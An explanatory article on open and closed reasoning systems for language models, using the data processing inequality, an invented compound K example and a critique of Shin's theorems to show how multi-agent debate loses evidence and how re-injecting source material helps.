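# Open and closed reasoning systems: returning evidence to language models between rounds of reasoning

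## What are open and closed reasoning systems?

A language model can work on a problem in several steps, each time reading text that it or another model has already written and adding more. In an open reasoning system, later steps still have access to the source material that the reasoning should rest on, while in a closed one they have only the earlier outputs. The difference matters most in tasks such as checking a scientific claim against a paper, where people want both the right verdict and reasons they can trace to the paper. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Shin (2026) expressed the distinction mathematically and tested it mainly on debates among copies of one model.

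### A claim, an abstract and three rounds

In an invented example, someone wants to check the claim "Compound K lowers blood pressure", and the only source is a short abstract whose main sentence is "Compound K lowered blood pressure in mice at high doses." That sentence has two qualifiers, "in mice" and "at high doses". The abstract is the evidence set, or E, the source material that a piece of reasoning should rest on. In other tasks, E might contain dozens of passages.

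Three separate runs of one model receive the claim and the abstract, and each writes a verdict with reasons. All three conclude that the evidence supports the claim, and all mention the mice and the doses. Three rounds of discussion follow, in which each run reads the earlier outputs and writes a new one. O^t stands for the output of round t. Shin counts the opening answers as O^0, whereas many debate papers call them round 1.

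Suppose the instances never see the abstract again. In round 1, one of them shortens its reason to "high doses lowered blood pressure in the study". In round 2, another adopts that wording because it is brief and nothing in it looks wrong. By round 3, all three agree that the claim stands because high doses of compound K lower blood pressure. Their verdict is the same as at the start, but their reasons no longer mention mice, so someone who has only O^3 cannot tell whether the study used mice, rats or people.

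This is a closed system because the models receive only earlier outputs in later rounds. Pasting the abstract into the prompt for round 2 would make it open. This step is called re-injection, which means putting source evidence back into the model's input after it was first shown. An open system can also let the model search for new evidence. The definition concerns only access to evidence, so a model given the abstract again may still copy its neighbour's sentence.

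A transcript, the full record of earlier rounds, is an intermediate case. With a transcript, the instances in round 3 could find "in mice" in the opening answers, but not a detail that none of those answers had copied, such as the number of animals. So a system with a transcript of outputs alone is still closed, though it loses less information. Many real transcripts also contain the first prompt, and if that prompt includes the abstract, the evidence is still available in later rounds.

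In control engineering, "open" and "closed" mean nearly the opposite. In closed-loop control, a sensor measures the result and feeds it back to the controller, as when a thermostat reads the room's temperature and switches the boiler. Open-loop control has no such feedback, so a boiler on a timer burns for an hour however warm the room is. Shin's diagrams label debate a "closed loop" and the evidence-consulting alternative an "open loop", but an engineer would call debate open-loop because it runs without that feedback. The thermodynamic sense is a better guide, because an open system in thermodynamics can exchange matter with its surroundings.

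### Faithfulness, accuracy and factuality

Accuracy is how often the final answer is right, whatever the reasoning. If the official label for the claim about compound K is "supported", the answer after round 3 is accurate. Faithfulness here means the degree to which the evidence set supports the stated reasoning. Round 3 is less faithful than the opening answers, because a study of mice does not support a statement about blood pressure in general. Factuality is whether statements are true, whether or not E supports them. If a later trial found that high doses of compound K lower blood pressure in people, the sentence from round 3 would be true but still unfaithful to the abstract.

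Faithfulness matters even if the sentence is true, because nobody could have known that from the abstract, which is equally consistent with the compound working in people and with it not working. *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) makes this point formally for knowledge graphs, which are networks of recorded facts. Grounding is relative to the observed evidence, and that evidence cannot in general distinguish an unsupported chain of reasoning that is false from one that is true but unrecorded.

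An experiment in *RASER* (2026) deliberately separates these properties. It took questions for which a search had already found passages containing the answer, replaced the correct answer in those passages with a plausible wrong one, and ran the models again. GPT-OSS-120B, a large open-weight model, kept the original answer on 38% of the edited questions, while the much smaller Llama-3-8B kept it on 9%. The original answer is still accurate and factual, but the edited passages contradict it, so a model that keeps it has probably drawn on what it learned in training. A model that follows the edited passages gives an answer that is faithful to them but wrong. Keeping the original answer is better in a quiz, but it is a hazard for someone who needs to know what a particular study found, and an accuracy score would not reveal the problem.

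"Faithful" has another common meaning in research on chain of thought, the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. There it usually means that the written steps actually produced the answer. A model could cite the abstract accurately but take its verdict from memory. It would then be faithful to the evidence but unfaithful in this other sense.

### Counting what survives

In the theory, Shin defines faithfulness as the mutual information between the evidence set and the output of a round. Mutual information is the average number of bits we learn about one variable by observing another. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers.

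In a large hypothetical set of abstracts like the one on compound K, half describe work in mice and half work in people. Independently of species, half found an effect only at high doses and half at any dose. A model summarises an abstract drawn at random, and a reader sees only the summary. If summaries always report both features correctly, the reader gains two bits. If they report the dose finding correctly but never mention the species, the reader gains one. If they always name a species but get it wrong a quarter of the time, the species part gives the reader only about 0.19 bits, because the reader cannot tell which summaries are wrong.

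Mutual information tracks whether the evidence can be recovered from the text, not whether the source supports what the text says. A model that writes "in mice" under every abstract conveys nothing about the species, even though its sentence about compound K happens to match the source. A model that always swaps the two species, writing "people" for mice and "mice" for people, contradicts its source in every statement but still conveys the full bit, because a reader who knows the habit can undo it. Shin uses a separate score to measure whether the text is a fair account of the evidence, and he does not present it as a direct estimate of mutual information.

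### The four conditions for a closed protocol

Shin marks a protocol as closed when four conditions hold together:

- Shared parameters: every step runs on the same model, with the same numbers learned in training.
- Evidence given once: E enters at the start, and nothing puts it back later.
- Dependence on the last step only: what a model writes in one round depends on the outputs of the round just before and on the model's parameters, with no memory of anything older.
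- Symmetric aggregation: the protocol combines the instances' outputs without privileging any of them, as an equal vote does.

The discussion of compound K meets all four conditions if each instance sees only the latest three answers. Under these conditions, the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a message cannot add information about its source, limits how much information about the abstract any later round can retain.

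Only two of the conditions keep the abstract from later rounds, namely that the evidence is given once and that each step depends only on the previous one. Mixing different models in one discussion breaks the condition of shared parameters, but Shin accepts that this does not make the system open, because without new evidence the later rounds still cannot contain more information about E than the opening answers did. A protocol can therefore fail Shin's test and still be closed in the plain sense that its later rounds have no access to the source.

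Shin's list of closed protocols includes debate, single-model chain of thought and Reflexion-style self-critique, in which a model criticises its own attempt and tries again. It leaves out self-consistency, which samples many independent answers and takes the most common one, because no answer builds on another. A model reasoning about an abstract normally has the abstract in its input throughout and can draw on it at every step, so Shin's claim covers only the versions of chain of thought that keep conditioning on earlier reasoning without the source. His experiments centre on debate, and he offers the extension to other protocols as a conjecture for others to test.

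### Debate and retrieval

Multi-agent debate is the best-known method of this kind. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a model first answer a question alone. Each copy then received the others' answers, with an instruction to use them as advice and give an updated answer, and the exchange repeated. They mostly used three copies and two rounds. On a hundred grade-school mathematics problems, a 2023 ChatGPT model got 77% right alone and 85% after debate. A majority vote usually decides the final answer, and voting may account for much of the improvement. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a small Qwen model vote on their opening answers without discussion. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 76.9%, compared with 73.8% for the best of their debate set-ups.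 All these figures measure the accuracy of final answers and do not show what happened to the reasons behind them.

Multi-agent debate has no agreed definition. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found that most used the same design, more out of convention than from comparing alternatives. In this design, participants read each other's messages word for word, memory is short, and a vote ends the debate. In 81.5% of the approaches they catalogued, all participants ran on the same underlying model, which fits Shin's condition of shared parameters.

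Whether such a debate is closed depends on whether the prompts for later rounds include the evidence. In the standard protocol, as Choi and colleagues describe it, each participant receives the original question again in every round, along with its peers' latest answers. If the abstract on compound K is part of the question, participants see it again each time. Du and colleagues' original prompt for mathematics repeats the problem in later rounds, but their prompt for multiple-choice exam questions does not. These prompts are still in use, for example in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026). In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), each participant keeps the question and also its own accumulated dialogue history through all three answer rounds. Shin's "standard" debate is stricter than much of what is called debate, and he says that his limit does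 not cover debates that include the evidence in every prompt.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a document collection for passages relevant to a query and adds them to the model's input before the model writes. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, credit the term to Lewis and colleagues and explain that the method is appealing because training freezes a model's knowledge, while a collection can be kept up to date. They divide current systems by who controls the search. In a pipeline, the designer fixes the sequence in advance, including any loops. In an agentic system, the model decides as it goes whether to search, what to search for and how often. Retrieval alone does not make a system open in the sense used here, because a system can search once before the opening answers and then run three rounds of discussion among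 the instances without any new evidence.

*HEDGE* (2026) combines debate with retrieval. Three to six participants debate for at most 15 rounds, and they can propose, refute, question or retrieve. This makes the debate an open system, at least in the rounds where a participant retrieves.

### What can go back to the model

The simplest option is to return the same source text. In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026), a model searches for documents and keeps notes on what it still needs and what it has concluded. When the search ends, a separate call to the same model receives only the original question and the retrieved source text, so mistakes in the notes cannot pass directly into the answer. For compound K, this would mean discarding the discussion after round 3 and giving the claim and the abstract to a fresh instance. That would restore the words "in mice" but lose anything useful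 the discussion had worked out.

Retrieving new passages changes the evidence set. In *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026), each iteration breaks the query into new sub-queries, fetches documents, and adds units of text generated from them to a pool that persists to the end. A second search about compound K might find a trial in people. The larger pool would then support the sentence from round 3, even though the original abstract does not, so anyone judging whether the sentence is faithful has to specify the evidence set. Because the units are generated from the documents, they may also omit a qualifier that the documents included.

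A narrower option is to return only verified quotations. The model quotes its source, a program checks that the words occur there, and the quotations that pass go on to the next round. This prevents invented quotations but not selective quoting. For example, "Compound K lowered blood pressure" exactly matches words in the abstract but omits both qualifiers. Shin's own protocol, Evidence-Grounded Socratic Reasoning (EGSR), uses retrieved passages to answer probing questions and returns those answers.

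Tools can produce results that no existing document contains. Motger and colleagues found a verifier role in 6% of the debate approaches they reviewed, and in one of these the verifier tests code that the other participants wrote. A failed test is evidence from outside the conversation, and it doesn't depend on whether the participants agree. But a test provides evidence only about what it checks. Rerunning the statistics on compound K, for example, could confirm the drop in blood pressure without revealing that it was measured in mice.

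## Why can a closed chain not recover lost evidence?

Once every output has dropped "in mice", further discussion of compound K cannot establish which species the study used. The models have only three sentences, which could have come from an abstract about either mice or people. They can guess, but a reader cannot tell which guesses are right. The data processing inequality formalizes this as a limit on how many bits about the evidence a later round can contain.

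### The data processing inequality

The theorem applies to a chain E → O^0 → O^1. The arrows mean that O^1 depends on the evidence only through O^0, so a reader who already has O^0 learns nothing more about E from O^1. Statisticians call this a Markov chain. I(E; O^0) stands for the mutual information between the evidence and the opening answers, and I(E; O^1 | O^0) for the bits that O^1 adds for a reader who already has O^0. In this chain the second quantity is zero. The inequality is

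I(E; O^1) ≤ I(E; O^0).

To prove it, count the information that both outputs together contain about E, in two different orders:

I(E; O^0, O^1) = I(E; O^0) + I(E; O^1 | O^0)

I(E; O^0, O^1) = I(E; O^1) + I(E; O^0 | O^1)

The last term of the first line is zero. Setting the right-hand sides equal then gives

I(E; O^1) = I(E; O^0) − I(E; O^0 | O^1).

Conditional mutual information is never negative, so O^1 cannot contain more information about E than O^0 did. The subtracted term is the loss, which is the information about E that O^0 still adds once O^1 is known. The same argument applies to every later link, however capable the model is.

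In the earlier example, half the abstracts are about mice and half are about people, so the species carries one bit of information. Each pass, including the first reading of the abstract, swaps the species with probability 0.1. After two passes, the text is wrong if exactly one pass made a swap, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If the text is wrong with probability p, it retains 1 + p log2 p + (1 − p) log2(1 − p) bits of information about the species.

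| Passes | Chance that the species is wrong | Bits left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.244 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.446 | 0.008 |

The second pass happens to correct a mistake from the first in 1% of cases, but for every reading it corrects, it gets nine wrong that the first pass had right.

### Shin's Theorem 1, with corrections

Shin applies the inequality to debate. Here O^t is the whole set of answers from round t. Under his conditions the evidence and the rounds form a chain E → O^0 → O^1 → … → O^T, and his Theorem 1 is

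𝔼[I(E; O^{t+1})] ≤ 𝔼[I(E; O^t)],

where 𝔼 denotes an expected value. He adds that the inequality is strict whenever the step between rounds is non-injective, which means that two different sets of answers can produce the same new output. Majority votes and summaries are his examples.

The central claim is the data processing inequality, which is correct, but the expectation around it is redundant. Mutual information is already an average over the possible abstracts and the model's random choices, so each round has a single value. Debates differ in whether the text happens to be right, as in the 1% of lucky repairs, but the phrase "in expectation" might wrongly suggest that information rises in some debates and falls in others.

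The claim about strictness is false. Suppose three models read the abstract independently and each names the wrong species with probability 0.1. A program then replaces the list of each model's answer with a count, such as "two for mice, one for people". This step is non-injective because it reduces eight possible lists to four possible counts. But it loses no information about the abstract, because the models are equally reliable and so which one dissented doesn't matter.

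By the proof above, the loss in a round is I(E; O^t | O^{t+1}). It is zero exactly when the new output is sufficient for E, meaning that it keeps everything in the old output that bears on the evidence. Shin's formula for the loss is equal to this quantity, but he then incorrectly repeats that it is zero only for injective steps. A summary that removes greetings and repetition may lose no evidence, even though it isn't injective. The theorem therefore doesn't determine how much evidence real debates lose, which has to be measured.

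The theorem also applies only to all the answers of a round taken together, so a single answer can still gain information in a closed round. If one opening answer mentions only the mice and another only the high doses, each model may mention both after reading the other's answer. The set of answers contains no more information than before, but a person who reads just one final answer is better informed. Shin defines faithfulness first for individual instances and then for their average, and he acknowledges that the theorem holds for the joint quantity.

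The theorem also does not limit Shin's separate score for how well the evidence supports a text, although he writes that it does. A model with no access to the abstract can raise that score by deleting a sentence that the abstract does not support.

### The ceiling on a vote

Some protocols keep only the winning verdict. A variable with K possible values has an entropy of at most log2 K bits, and it cannot carry more information about the evidence than its entropy. A vote between "supported" and "not supported" therefore conveys at most one bit about the abstract. Adding "not enough information" as a third option raises the limit to about 1.58 bits. The limit is the same whether the evidence is one sentence or fifty papers. Publishing the vote count raises it somewhat, since three voters choosing between two verdicts can produce four different counts, which convey at most two bits.

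Voting can still be a good way to answer the question being voted on. With the three independent readers above, one reader's answer contains 0.53 bits about the species, the majority verdict contains 0.82, and all three answers together contain 0.86, so the vote loses about 0.05 bits. The larger loss is everything the ballot left out, such as the dose, the number of animals and the reasons.

The ceiling and the fall of Shin's support score to zero are separate facts, though Shin treats them as equivalent. A bare verdict can convey a full bit of information about the evidence, but it scores zero because it contains no statements for the score to check. A system that stores the voters' answers with the verdict avoids both problems.

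### When the evidence stays in the prompt

If the prompt for every round includes the abstract, O^{t+1} depends directly on E and the rounds no longer form a closed chain. Theorem 1 then gives no ordering between one round and the next. The theorem therefore does not apply to standard debate when the repeated question contains the abstract, or to ordinary chain of thought with the abstract in its prompt.

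Shin argues that long internal reasoning increases the loss, because every additional step compresses what remains of the evidence. That would follow only if the earlier text disappeared. Even when the source is missing from the prompt, a model that keeps its opening answer and all later steps in view has

I(E; O^0, O^1, …, O^t) = I(E; O^0),

so the information in the full transcript stays constant however long the chain becomes. Loss sets in when a system truncates its history or replaces it with a summary, as long-running agents often do. None of this guarantees that a model will attend to evidence in its prompt, which is a separate problem.

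### One agent or several?

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use the same inequality to compare a single model with a team of model calls that pass messages. They consider information about the right answer, Y, whereas Shin considers information about the evidence. C is the full context available to a single agent, including its earlier reasoning, and M is the messages a team derives from C. Since M depends on Y only through C, I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

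Tran and Kiela also derive that the lowest achievable error rate of a single agent with the full context C cannot be higher than that of a team answering from messages. The single agent could write the same messages to itself and then answer from them in the best possible way. This assumes perfect use of context, meaning that the single agent extracts everything relevant from C, however long or cluttered it is. When Tran and Kiela drop this assumption and let the agent work from a degraded version of C, the result no longer establishes which design can achieve the lower error rate.

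Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams the same cap on thinking tokens, the pieces of text a model generates before its answer. Four 2025 models answered questions that require several linked facts, with caps from 100 to 10,000 tokens. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8%, debate 38.8%, and a sequential team, in which workers handle successive steps, 37.9%. At 10,000 tokens, the figures were 42.6%, 42.0% and 38.7%. Teams did better at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela found that neither design produced useful reasoning at that cap.

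Some of the failures look like the loss in the theorem. In 23 of the 124 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly alone but incorrectly as a sequential team, the right answer appeared somewhere in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. The single agent had the same fault less often, in 9 of the 72 questions that only the team got right. The experiment matches the theory only loosely, however, because in one of the tested designs every worker receives the full question and so does not depend on messages alone.

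Tran and Kiela also deliberately corrupted the context for one model, Qwen3-30B. When they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, the sequential team overtook the single agent. When they instead appended irrelevant sentences on similar topics, both designs performed worse, but the single agent stayed ahead.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model when this reversal should happen. A single agent carries its whole history, so its chance of failure at each step rises as the context fills. A team can start each worker with a fresh context, but each worker then depends on a summary from the one before. The "handoff tax", h, is the extra failure caused by starting from the summary, after allowing for the shorter context. They measure failure as the negative logarithm of the chance of success, which lets them add losses over steps.

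In the simplest version, this loss rises by λ for each token of context, each step adds k tokens, and a summary takes up s tokens. A chain of one-step workers then beats a single agent on tasks of more than

2(h + λs) / (λk)

steps. Their illustration is an agent that reconciles a ledger. With k = 400, s = 300, λ = 0.000005 and h = 0.02, the formula gives 21.5, so one agent should handle up to 21 transactions and a chain of workers should do better from 22 onwards. If accuracy does not depend on context length, the team never wins. That is Tran and Kiela's conclusion, which Anchan and Sen recover as a special case.

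Anchan and Sen tested the model with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight language model, on ledgers where some entries refer to an earlier transaction only by its identifier. A worker that needs the amount can get it only from the handoff note, and cannot reconstruct it if the note omits it. From separate measurements of context degradation and handoff loss, they predicted that five-step workers would start to win at 10 transactions. The team won at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, with a success rate within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. They tested no ledgers shorter than 20 transactions, so the predicted crossing point remains untested.

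A chain of handoffs need not lose information. Anchan and Sen cite a system by Meyerson and colleagues that solved a million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle without an error. Each call received the full disk position, which is all the next move depends on, and the system took a vote at each step. They also cite a theorem by Ao and colleagues in which the loss from replacing a full history H with a message M is I(Y; H | M). This has the same form as the corrected loss in Shin's theorem, with the answer Y in place of the evidence, and is also zero when the message is sufficient.

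*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves that if every agent sees the same evidence, or if their private evidence adds nothing relevant to what they share, no conversation among them can add information about the answer. But the paper notes that this result describes an ideal reader with unlimited computation. Real models often improve when they use more computation on the same text, and conversation is one way to do that. The inequality therefore doesn't predict whether debate or independent sampling will score higher when both use the same amount of computation.

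In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's re-analysis of published results, Tran and Kiela's teams score 0.7 percentage points below the single agent on average. Excluding the sequential design, which he counts as one continued line of thought, gives the teams a 0.2-point lead. That lead depends on including the results at the 100-token cap. Over the five larger caps, debate averages about 1.4 points below the single agent in Tran and Kiela's results, so the single agent keeps a modest advantage. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own test of Llama 3.1 8B on difficult exam questions, debate scored 1.5 points below voting with equal token use, with a 95% interval from 6.5 below to 3.5 above.

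Conversation could add information if the agents started with different evidence. In a second test, five agents all saw the same four facts, which favoured a wrong candidate. Six more facts favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of them. Debate found the right candidate in 18.2% of cases, below the 25% expected from guessing among four candidates. A single call with all ten facts found it in 92.5%. All five agents mentioned both of their private facts in only 6% of cases, so the useful evidence rarely entered the conversation in full.

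### Debate and belief in the right answer

Choi and colleagues reach a related result without the data processing inequality. In their model, each participant has a set of weights on the possible answers and draws its answer with probabilities that follow those weights. After each round, it adds one to an answer's weight for every participant it heard give that answer. If the average belief among those it hears equals its own, the round does not change its expected belief in the right answer. Identical participants who all hear one another meet this condition at the start. The classical analogue is an urn from which someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. The expected share of each colour stays the same, although the actual share varies from draw to draw.

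Individual debates can still drift far in either direction. Three participants who each begin with 60% belief in the right answer might end near certainty or near zero, as long as the average over many debates remains 60%. In *PACE*, for example, all five debaters agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of exam questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers, even though debate's overall accuracy was close to that of voting.

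The result is about answers and does not cover evidence. In the model, only the number of votes matters, so an answer that quotes the abstract has the same influence as one that gives no reason. Choi and colleagues also tried a debate in which any participant that reached the right answer kept it from then on. With five rounds, average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 71% to 83%. But this rule requires an answer key, which is information from outside the debate.

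### Information that is present but hard to use

The main objection to this argument is that reasoning would seem pointless if Shannon's measure of information were all that mattered. Working through a long division adds no information about the answer, because the numbers already determine it. People and models still do it because it turns the information they have into a form they can use.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this precise. They fix a family V of prediction methods available to the reader. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average error, measured as negative log probability, that any method in V achieves when it predicts Y from X. H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without X. Usable information is the difference:

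I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible method, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, processing can increase usable information. The paper's example is an encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computation could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions contain the same Shannon information about the sender's plans. For a reader who cannot break the code, the encrypted version contains almost no usable information, and decrypting it increases that amount.

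Something similar can happen in a closed discussion. Suppose an opening answer describes the animals only as "C57BL/6", the name of a common strain of laboratory mouse. A reader who does not know the name learns nothing about the species. If a model in the next round writes "mice" instead, that reader gains usable information, although no model consulted the abstract again. The reader would also gain usable information if an opening answer gave only the paper's title and a later model remembered the paper from training. The title already identified the abstract, so the Shannon information was never lost.

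Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. A better description, from *Data Checklist* (2024), is that a transformation can make existing information more usable without creating any, so the inequality still holds for total information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same distinction between total information and the part that a given predictor can extract. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) goes further by proposing epiplexity, a new measure of the structure that an observer with limited computation can learn from data. Epiplexity excludes content that such an observer could only treat as random, and under this measure computation can create information.

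These replies show that a closed round can sometimes help, but it still cannot recover a detail that is no longer in the text. If the only finding in all three answers is that "high doses lowered blood pressure", and the wording would have been the same for studies in mice and in people, further reasoning cannot determine which species was studied.

### Closed systems that improve

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, makes the strongest case for closed systems. He argues that an agent that learns only from its own outputs can master any desired ability under three conditions. Its feedback must be informative and stay aligned with what an outside observer wants, its experience must be broad enough, and it must have enough capacity and computing power. He calls this process Socratic learning when it takes place in language. Unlike Shin's Socratic protocol, which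 has a similar name, Schaul's system by definition does not look up evidence.

Schaul's example is a system that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. The system contains an agent, a proof verifier, and a collection of theorems and conjectures. The agent earns a reward for each new verified proof and stores useful intermediate results, which it builds on until it reaches the goal. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis in November 2026 while working with the model Claude. According to the report, the proof has 17 million lines in Lean, a language for computer-checkable mathematics, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. Because a person took part, this was not a closed system in Schaul's sense, but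 the proof relies on the kind of verification he described.

Schaul and Shin make claims about different things. Schaul measures the growing ability of an agent that changes its parameters as it learns, whereas Shin measures what remains of a particular source when the models stay fixed. A proof follows from axioms the system already has, so the system can find it by making that information usable. But no axioms determine whether a certain study used mice or people, so a closed system could become far better at biology and still have no way to find out.

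Schaul also wrote in 2024 that no current method of training language models supplied a good enough feedback signal for purely closed learning, and warned that a learned critic may become exploitable as the system's outputs change. A proof checker largely avoids this problem because it tests each step against fixed rules. A critic in the discussion of compound K has no fixed rule for checking the species. It can test whether the three answers agree and whether the reasoning is coherent, but a statement that wrongly generalises from mice to people would pass both tests.

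## What does putting the evidence back guarantee?

If the models receive the abstract on compound K again after round 3, one of them can find the phrase "in mice" and write it down. It may also overlook the phrase, or restore it and drop the dose. Shin's Theorem 2 shows that renewed access to the evidence cannot leave the system with less information than before if each round adds to the earlier output without replacing any of it.

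### Theorem 2

The theorem covers protocols in which each new output is a pair:

O^{t+1} = (O^t, A^{t+1})

A^{t+1} is new material that a model produces with direct access to E, such as a retrieved passage or an answer to a question about the abstract. Shin proves that

I(E; O^{t+1}) ≥ I(E; O^t).

The proof takes one line. By the chain rule for mutual information,

I(E; O^t, A^{t+1}) = I(E; O^t) + I(E; A^{t+1} | O^t),

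and the last term is never negative. The gain in a round is exactly that term, which is the information about E in the new material that the old output lacked.

The proof does not use the assumption that A^{t+1} comes from E. The information about the abstract could not fall even if the models appended a weather report to the transcript, because the old output would still be there. The guarantee against a fall therefore comes entirely from keeping the transcript. Re-injection makes a rise possible, since in a closed system the last term is always zero.

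Access to the evidence without a transcript guarantees no such minimum. If a model rereads the abstract carelessly and overwrites a careful summary, the system ends up with a worse one.

Shin's Lemma 2 asserts that his own protocol, EGSR, meets the condition because its running verdict contains the previous one. But a running verdict normally replaces the previous one. If it changes from "supported" to "not enough information", a person who sees only the new verdict cannot recover the old one. Shin also says that EGSR removes or qualifies claims that fail a check, and when it removes a claim, the new text no longer contains everything in the old text. The theorem therefore covers EGSR only if the system stores the earlier text along with the questions, passages and answers.

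### One bit over three rounds

We can separate the two ingredients using the earlier example, in which the species is one bit and each pass gets it wrong with probability 0.1. The table shows how many bits of information about the species are available after the first, second and third outputs.

| | Evidence read once | Evidence re-read in every round |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest output kept | 0.53, 0.32, 0.20 | 0.53, 0.53, 0.53 |
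| All outputs kept | 0.53, 0.53, 0.53 | 0.53, 0.74, 0.86 |

The top left cell is the closed chain of Theorem 1. Keeping the transcript stops the loss, but later copies add nothing to the first reading. Re-reading without a transcript also keeps the information at 0.53 bits, since each output is a fresh reading and the system discards the earlier ones. That row assumes every reading is equally good. If the second reading had an error rate of 0.2, the information would drop to 0.28 bits.

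Only the combination produces a rise, and its figures assume that the readings err independently. Two such readings agree 82% of the time, and when they agree they are wrong in only 1.2% of cases. In the other 18% they disagree and provide no information, so the average is 0.74 bits. The third figure, 0.86, matches the figure for three independent readers in the previous section, because one model that reads three times with independent errors is equivalent to three models that read once each.

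A system can get this benefit by storing a sufficient summary of the earlier readings, such as a count of how many named each species, instead of every word. A full transcript is the safest choice when nobody knows in advance which details will matter.

### Misreading the same way each time

Independence is a strong assumption when one model reads the same text repeatedly. Suppose the abstract calls the animals "subjects", and the model misreads this as people. If it rereads the sentence, it will probably make the same mistake. In the extreme case, the second reading always repeats the first, right or wrong. Then I(E; A^{t+1} | O^t) is zero and the bottom right cell becomes 0.53, 0.53, 0.53, even though the system keeps everything and consults the source every time.

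Repetition can mislead here because agreement looks like confirmation. A reader who assumes that three matching readings are independent would put the chance of error at about 0.14%, but if the readings are copies of one another, it is still 10%, the same as for a single reading.

Real cases probably lie in between. Anchan and Sen model repeated samples from one base model, where the samples share some of their failures. In their worked example, each sample fails with probability ε, the failures of any two samples have correlation ρ, and the chance that all the samples fail never drops below ρε, however many there are. For the species, taking ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5 means that all the readings are wrong together for at least 5% of abstracts. The information then rises from 0.53 bits after one reading to 0.61 after two and 0.66 after three, and levels off at about 0.77 instead of approaching the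 full bit.

The remedy is to use readings that make different mistakes. Anchan and Sen summarise a theory by Yang and colleagues in which copies of one model soon stop adding new channels of information, whereas mixed groups of models keep adding them. Mixing models can therefore make re-reading in an open system more productive. Asking a different question about the same passage might help for the same reason. So might a simple program that searches the abstract for species names, because its errors, though plentiful, are unlikely to be the same as the model's.

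### "Sub-martingale" and "optional stopping"

Shin describes the information in an open system as a sub-martingale, which is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, is at least its current value. An example is a gambler's winnings in a favourable game. As with Theorem 1, I(E; O^t) has a single value for each round, such as 0.53, 0.74 and 0.86, so it does not vary at random. A list of fixed numbers that never decreases trivially satisfies the definition, so the term is correct but adds nothing to the inequality.

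The same goes for Shin's use of Doob's convergence theorem to show that faithfulness approaches a limit on every run. Any sequence that never falls and has a ceiling approaches a limit. The ceiling here is H(E), the entropy of the evidence, and Shin writes that EGSR climbs towards it. The theorem does not guarantee that faithfulness reaches H(E), and shared misreadings keep it from doing so.

A related quantity, the reduction in an ideal reader's uncertainty about the species in a single run, does vary from run to run. It is 0.53 bits after one reading. After two independent readings of the abstract, it is about 0.90 bits if they agree and zero if they disagree, so in the 18% of runs where they disagree, the reader is less certain after the second reading than after the first. The average after two readings is 0.74 bits. This quantity is a sub-martingale, and its average in each round is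 the mutual information. Choi and colleagues' result on debate also uses martingale vocabulary correctly, since a participant's belief in an answer does move at random.

The distinction matters for stopping rules. EGSR stops when its checks pass a threshold. Shin applies the optional stopping theorem, which concerns the expected value of a random process when a rule ends it, and concludes that expected faithfulness is no lower at the stopping point than at the start. This is right for a system that keeps its transcript, but for the simpler reason that the transcript still includes the opening answer.

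However, his formula does not give the amount of information in the stopped transcript. Suppose a system reads the abstract twice, stops if the readings agree, and otherwise reads it once more. Averaging the fixed values for two and three readings, weighted by how often the system stops at each, gives 0.82 × 0.74 + 0.18 × 0.86, or about 0.76 bits. The transcript actually carries 0.84 bits, because the system uses the third reading only when the first two cancel out. If the system instead stopped on disagreement and read again after agreement, the transcript would carry 0.77 bits, but the formula would give 0.84.

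### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 2 concerns what a perfect reader could recover from the whole transcript, and it does not guarantee that a model will use that information. The final answer is one more processing step, so the data processing inequality applies to it, and a transcript that mentions mice three times can still end in a paragraph that omits them. Keeping everything also lengthens the context, which has the drawback that Anchan and Sen describe, so a designer who follows the theorem literally may produce a complete record that the model reads badly.

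The theorem also depends on how E is defined. It doesn't cover a second study that a search finds in round 2, unless the designer defined E from the start as the whole collection. Nor does it guarantee that the evidence is accurate. If the abstract misreports the dose, a better record of the abstract will still contain the mistake.

More information also doesn't guarantee a better answer. With one reading, the best guess about the species is right 90% of the time. With two independent readings, it is right whenever both are right (81%) and in half of the cases where they disagree (9%). Accuracy therefore stays at 90%, although the information rises from 0.53 to 0.74 bits. The second reading does show the reader which answers to distrust. A third reading breaks the ties and brings accuracy to 97.2%.

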